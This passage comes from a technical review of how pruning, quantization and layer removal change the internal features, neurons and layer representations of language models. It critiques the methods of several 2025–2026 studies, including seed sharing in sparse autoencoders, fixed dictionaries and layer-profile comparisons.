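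The intact models had perplexities of 64, 410 and 18, so many of the pruned models were badly damaged. Wanda preserved more features in all of these comparisons. The researchers write that it also consistently predicted text better, but their figures for Gemma 3 show that it did worse at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity.

Borobia and colleagues' most surprising finding is that rare features tended to survive pruning better than frequent ones. They divided each intact model's features into five groups by how often they were active. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest features survived but only 14.6% of the most frequent ones. In 11 of 17 combinations of model, method and sparsity, survival fell with every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they carry generic information and depend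 on weights that many features share.

They also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model than the lost ones. They switched off, one at a time, the 100 features with the best match in the pruned model and the 100 with the worst. In the intact Gemma 3, this changed next-token predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups were similarly close in the other models, so surviving features appeared to matter no more than lost ones.

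However, the test could easily have missed a difference. To switch off a feature, the researchers replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. Gemma 3's autoencoders left 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so inserting the reconstruction would change the predictions considerably even with no feature removed. Nearly all of the 0.695 may come from this reconstruction error, which is the same for every feature. Comparing the reconstruction with and without the feature would isolate the feature's effect.

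### A shared starting point

As a baseline for feature survival, Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds. Only 1% to 4% of the features matched, whereas 50% to 80% matched between intact and lightly pruned models. They conclude that their survival rates reflect the effects of pruning and not the instability of autoencoders.

But for the comparisons between intact and pruned models they used "seed 0", apparently on both sides. If so, both autoencoders began with the same random directions, and feature 500 in one dictionary could match feature 500 in the other partly because neither had moved far from its starting point. The baseline used different seeds, so a shared starting point couldn't raise its match rate. Two dictionaries of the same unpruned model might match 3% of the time with different seeds and 90% with the same seed, in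 which case 3% would be the wrong baseline.

The low baseline makes this more worrying. Using a similar threshold, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the features in their GPT-2 autoencoders reappeared in almost every run. The 1% to 4% match rate here suggests that the starting point had an unusually strong influence on these dictionaries.

Shared seeds could also produce the result about rare features. These TopK autoencoders activate 64 features per token, and training adjusts a feature only when it is active. Rare features therefore get fewer adjustments and presumably stay closer to their shared starting values, so they would match better even if pruning affected all features equally.

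A shared seed can't explain all of the matches between dictionaries. After magnitude pruning removed 60% of Gemma 3's weights, only 1.2% of features matched, so dictionaries that start from the same seed can still diverge when the models' activations differ enough. The shared seed also matters less when comparing Wanda with magnitude pruning, because it would raise the match rate for both. To separate the effect of the seed from the effect of pruning, one could train the pruned model's autoencoder from a different seed, or measure how well two dictionaries match when they share a seed but are trained on the intact model's activations from different text.

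### Keeping the dictionary fixed

One can avoid the problem of seeds by using a single dictionary for both models. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the original and the rounded version of a model on the same text, and passed both sets of activations through an autoencoder trained on the original. Each feature's score is the correlation between its activations in the two versions. Above 0.9 it counts as having survived, from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded, and below 0.5 as damaged. The results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were:

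| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

With 7 bits, the model got slightly better at predicting text, although 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Checking only perplexity would have missed this damage. The improvement may be a quirk of the evaluation, because the original model's perplexity was very high, at 458. When the original model was given more of the preceding text, its perplexity fell to 46, but 7-bit rounding still improved it by 6.5%.

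"Degraded" is a broad category. A feature with a correlation of 0.89 counts as degraded, although its activations in the two versions still share 79% of their variance. In the second model, Pythia-70M, 62% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a cutoff of 0.9, compared with 80% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. The damaged category is less ambiguous, and no Gemma features fell into it until rounding reached 5 bits.

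Duan also compared 6-bit rounding with magnitude pruning, removing about 16% to 18% of the weights to get a similar effect on perplexity. Largely the same features failed to survive both methods. The Jaccard index was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 for random sets of the same sizes. Pruning affected more features than rounding did in Gemma, so 0.79 is practically the highest possible value given the set sizes, and nearly every feature lost to rounding must also have been lost to pruning.

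### What a fixed dictionary can miss

A fixed dictionary detects each concept only along its old direction. In the two-neuron example from earlier, place names had the activations (3, 3), months (3, −3) and colours (−3, −3). Suppose compression moved place names to (−3, 3), which no other concept uses. The old place-name feature adds the two activations, so it would now be 0 on every place name, and the other two features would also be inactive. The concept would appear lost when measured with the fixed dictionary, although the model still separates place names perfectly from everything else.

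A newly trained dictionary would probably find the new direction. But Borobia and colleagues would still count the old feature as lost, because they match features by direction and the two directions are at right angles. To recognise the concept, they would have to match features by the tokens that activate them. A simpler check is to train a probe on the original model and test it on the compressed one. If it fails but a new probe trained on the compressed model succeeds, the compressed model still encodes the concept, but in a different way.

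This matters more if the model is retrained. Training can move a concept to a new direction and adapt the later layers to it. Compression alone doesn't adapt the later layers, so they could make little use of a concept that moved. A fixed dictionary is therefore better suited to measuring damage straight after compression than to tracking a concept through retraining.

A fixed dictionary can also give too favourable a picture if it is judged only by how well it reconstructs activations. After Wanda had removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model's perplexity was 34,020, so it had practically lost the ability to predict text. Borobia and colleagues found that a public autoencoder still left only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the intact model, and they conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable at this level of pruning. But a few dimensions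 with extreme values may account for most of the variance, in which case an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well and still miss changes in the other dimensions.

### Are rare features really more robust?

Both studies found that frequent features degrade more than less frequent ones. Duan's result cannot come from a shared seed, so it gives the pruning result some independent support. But Duan left out features active on fewer than one token in 1,000, which made up more than half of Gemma's dictionary, so the comparison provides little evidence about very rare features.

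In Duan's data, a feature's highest activation predicted its survival better than its rarity did. When Duan divided Gemma's features into four groups by highest activation, only 5% of the weakest group survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the strongest. We would expect this if compression adds a similar amount of noise to every feature.

Suppose that compression adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 whenever a feature is active. Under this simple model, the correlations between the original and the noisy activations are:

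| Activation when active | Active on 1% of tokens | Active on 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.993 |

Weak features fall below the cutoff of 0.9 and strong ones stay far above it, while a feature's frequency makes little difference. If rare features tend to be stronger when active, they will survive more often because of that strength, not because they are rare. Duan similarly concludes that rare features are no more fragile than others of comparable strength and may survive slightly better.

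### Why Wanda preserves more

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain the difference between pruning methods by how much each one changes a layer's output. If W is a weight matrix, ΔW the change that pruning makes to it and x the layer's input, they define the perturbation energy as

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖².

In the example with two weights, removing the 0.3 has an energy of (0.3 × 10)² = 9 and removing the 0.5 has an energy of (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.01. Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared weights it removes, regardless of the input x. Wanda includes the size of each input but treats the inputs as unrelated. SparseGPT also accounts for how inputs vary together. For example, if two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.3 and −0.3, their contributions cancel, so removing both weights doesn't change the output, but Wanda's scores don't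 reflect this.

Gupte and colleagues prove that an autoencoder's error on a token can grow by at most (1 + L) times the length of the change in its input, where L is a limit on how strongly the autoencoder reacts to changes. This bounds the damage but does not predict its actual size. They therefore measured it with fixed autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B after removing half of the weights. The figures are averages over all layers:

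| | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation energy | 0 | 52.7 | 26.5 | 24.1 |
| Variance explained | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Erasing one concept without harming others | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning has about twice the energy of Wanda and SparseGPT and does much more damage, especially to interventions on single concepts. The theory does not explain how Wanda and SparseGPT rank against each other, since Wanda has slightly more energy but mostly scores a little better.

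Gupte and colleagues also report that the middle layers are damaged most, even though the perturbation energy is lowest there. They attribute this to errors that accumulate from earlier layers, which fits their finding that pruning early layers less and later layers more with Wanda lowered perplexity from 212 to 148. However, the pattern depends on the measure. Under magnitude pruning, the late layers lost more of their explained variance than the middle ones (13% against 11%), and more of their ability to erase one concept selectively (83% against 79%). Duan found that in Pythia-70M, practically all features survived 6-bit rounding at layer 2, but only 62% did at layer 4. A layer profile made with dictionaries trained before compression can therefore change shape because the dictionaries fit some layers of the compressed model worse than others.

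### Counting neurons after rounding

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) studied MLP neurons instead of features. They compared six models at full precision with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions, mostly in the first, middle and last layers. The share of "dead" neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.4% at both full precision and 4 bits. Rounding reduced the number of neuron pairs with highly correlated activations in Phi-2, from about 907,000 to 782,000 with 4 bits, but slightly increased it in Llama-2-7B.

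Singh and Sajjad also counted salient neurons, those that contribute strongly to the model's answers to yes/no questions. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 of them in the three layers at full precision and 1,279 at 8 bits. The two sets could still have no neurons in common. They did not check whether the same neurons remained salient, so we can't tell from the study whether a map of individual neurons would still be accurate after rounding.

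In Mistral-7B, the first layer had 34% of the salient neurons at full precision (513 of 1,487) but only 13% at 4 bits (142 of 1,113). The number in the middle layer barely changed. However, a neuron counts as salient only if its score is above 80% of the highest score in its layer. If rounding raised the highest score in the first layer, other neurons there would drop below this threshold even if their own contributions stayed the same.

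### Removing whole layers

A transformer still runs without one of its layers, because the residual stream passes to the next layer without the removed layer's additions. Researchers often remove layers with low "block influence", meaning that the stream points in nearly the same direction before and after the layer.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, studied why models often keep working after losing several layers and then suddenly fail when more are removed. They gave models multiple-choice questions and converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the answer options, as if that layer were the last. Their decision margin is the score of the correct option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option, averaged over questions. In the intact models, the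 margin was negative in the early layers and turned positive fairly abruptly, at layer 18 in Llama3-8B and layer 19 in Llama2-7B, which both have 32 layers, and at layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

They then removed the layer with the lowest block influence, recalculated the scores and repeated the procedure. The first layers removed were mostly those after the transition, and removing them had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy collapsed once layers before the transition were removed. It collapsed earliest in Qwen3-4B, which has few layers after its transition.

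By that stage the models had already lost many layers, so the total number removed could also explain the collapse. Removing single layers from the intact Llama3-8B is a better test of location:

| Layers removed | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Completing a scenario (HellaSwag) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3% | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| 19 | 82.7% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
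| 18 and 19 | 65.7% | 51.0% | 77.8% |

Layer 17, just before the transition, matters much more than layer 19 on the first two tests but not on the third, so which layers are critical depends on the task. Even when the margin is negative, the early layers may encode the answer in a form that only later layers convert into scores for words. A probe might be able to read it earlier.

### How deep content can survive

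After Llama3-8B had lost half its layers and its accuracy had collapsed, the averaged activations of its remaining layers still resembled those of deep layers in the original model. Shi and colleagues compared layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high if two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The last of the 16 remaining layers was most similar to layer 24 of the intact model when they compared averaged activations, but to layer 9 when they compared activations at the token where the model produces its answer.

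The pruned model may still encode much of the content of the question and the options, but no longer combine it at the position where it has to answer. Some of this content should survive pruning, because the method removes layers that barely change the direction of the residual stream. The remaining layers therefore receive inputs similar to those they had before, and can keep adding much the same information.

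However, similarity between layers is only indirect evidence about concepts. Two layers can both separate biology questions from physics questions even if one has lost the distinction needed to answer them. On HellaSwag, the pruned Llama2-7B remained similar to the deep layers of the original even at the answer token, but its accuracy was no better than guessing. Training a probe for a particular concept on the pruned model would show directly whether that concept is still readable.

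### Why classification holds up better than generation

Models with missing layers can do well on multiple-choice tests and still be unable to write a usable answer. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Average score | Intact | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLP blocks |
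|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Maths word problems (one of the five generation tests) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Multiple-choice scores make the contrast look slightly larger than it is, because guessing would score about 40. Measured from that baseline, removing the MLP blocks reduced the model's multiple-choice ability by 17%, still far less than the 96% it lost on generation.

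He and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities and can magnify small changes. If the logits of two tokens change from (10, 9) to (9, 10), the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the first token's probability falls from 73% to 27%. The second reason is that generated text becomes part of the input, so errors accumulate. If a pruned model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, it has a 13% chance of completing a 200-token solution without one.

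The softmax matters when a model samples its next token from the probabilities. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the softmax cannot change the choice, because it preserves the order of the logits. The difference between generation and multiple-choice tests would then have to come from accumulated errors and the size of the vocabulary. In generation, any of tens of thousands of tokens can displace the right one, compared with only a few options in a multiple-choice test.

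Pruned models can fail even on tasks that require no writing. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at which digit from 0 to 9 they ranked first, which makes each sum effectively a multiple-choice question with ten options. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single layer near the middle caused a substantial drop.

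They found similar weak points for code. Removing layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets but left its output otherwise largely intact. Removing single layers affected summaries of news articles much less. The gap between classification and generation may therefore come partly from the abilities the tests require. Solving a maths problem depends on getting each calculation right, while many classification questions involve no exact calculation.

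### Comparing layer profiles when the layers have changed

If a concept peaks at layer 10 before pruning and at layer 7 afterwards, it may not have moved at all. Suppose researchers remove some layers from a 12-layer model, and the concept stays in the original layer 10:

| Layers removed | Original number of the peak layer | New position | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 of 12 | 83% |
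| 6, 7 and 8 | 10 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 11 and 12 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

By relative depth, the concept appears to move slightly earlier in one case and to the very end in the other. The original layer number stays the same in both, so it is best for testing whether the same weights still carry the concept. It works only for versions of one model, and the removed layers should appear in the profile as gaps, not as zeros. Removing layers can also raise the shares of the layers that remain. If layer 10 had 20% of the top neurons and the removed layers had 30%, layer 10 now has 20/70, or 29%, of the remaining top neurons, even though nothing in it has changed. The shares in the original profile should therefore be calculated using only the layers that both versions have.

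Models that never shared any layers require another method, and the simplest is to compare layers at the same relative depth. This assumes that models spread the same steps over their layers in the same proportions. Shi and colleagues measured decision transitions 56%, 59% and 83% of the way through the three models, which is evidence against that assumption.

The third option is to match each layer to the most similar layer of the other model, for example by CKA. This allows for steps that take up more layers in one model than in the other, but the match depends on which activations are compared. The last layer of the half-pruned Llama3-8B matches layer 24 or layer 9 of the original, depending on the tokens. Neighbouring layers also tend to be similar because they share most of the residual stream, so the best match may be only slightly better than the next best. It is safer to report the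 similarities between all pairs of layers, calculated on general text that was not selected for the concept. Otherwise the concept could determine which layers match, and the comparison might hide the shift it was meant to detect.
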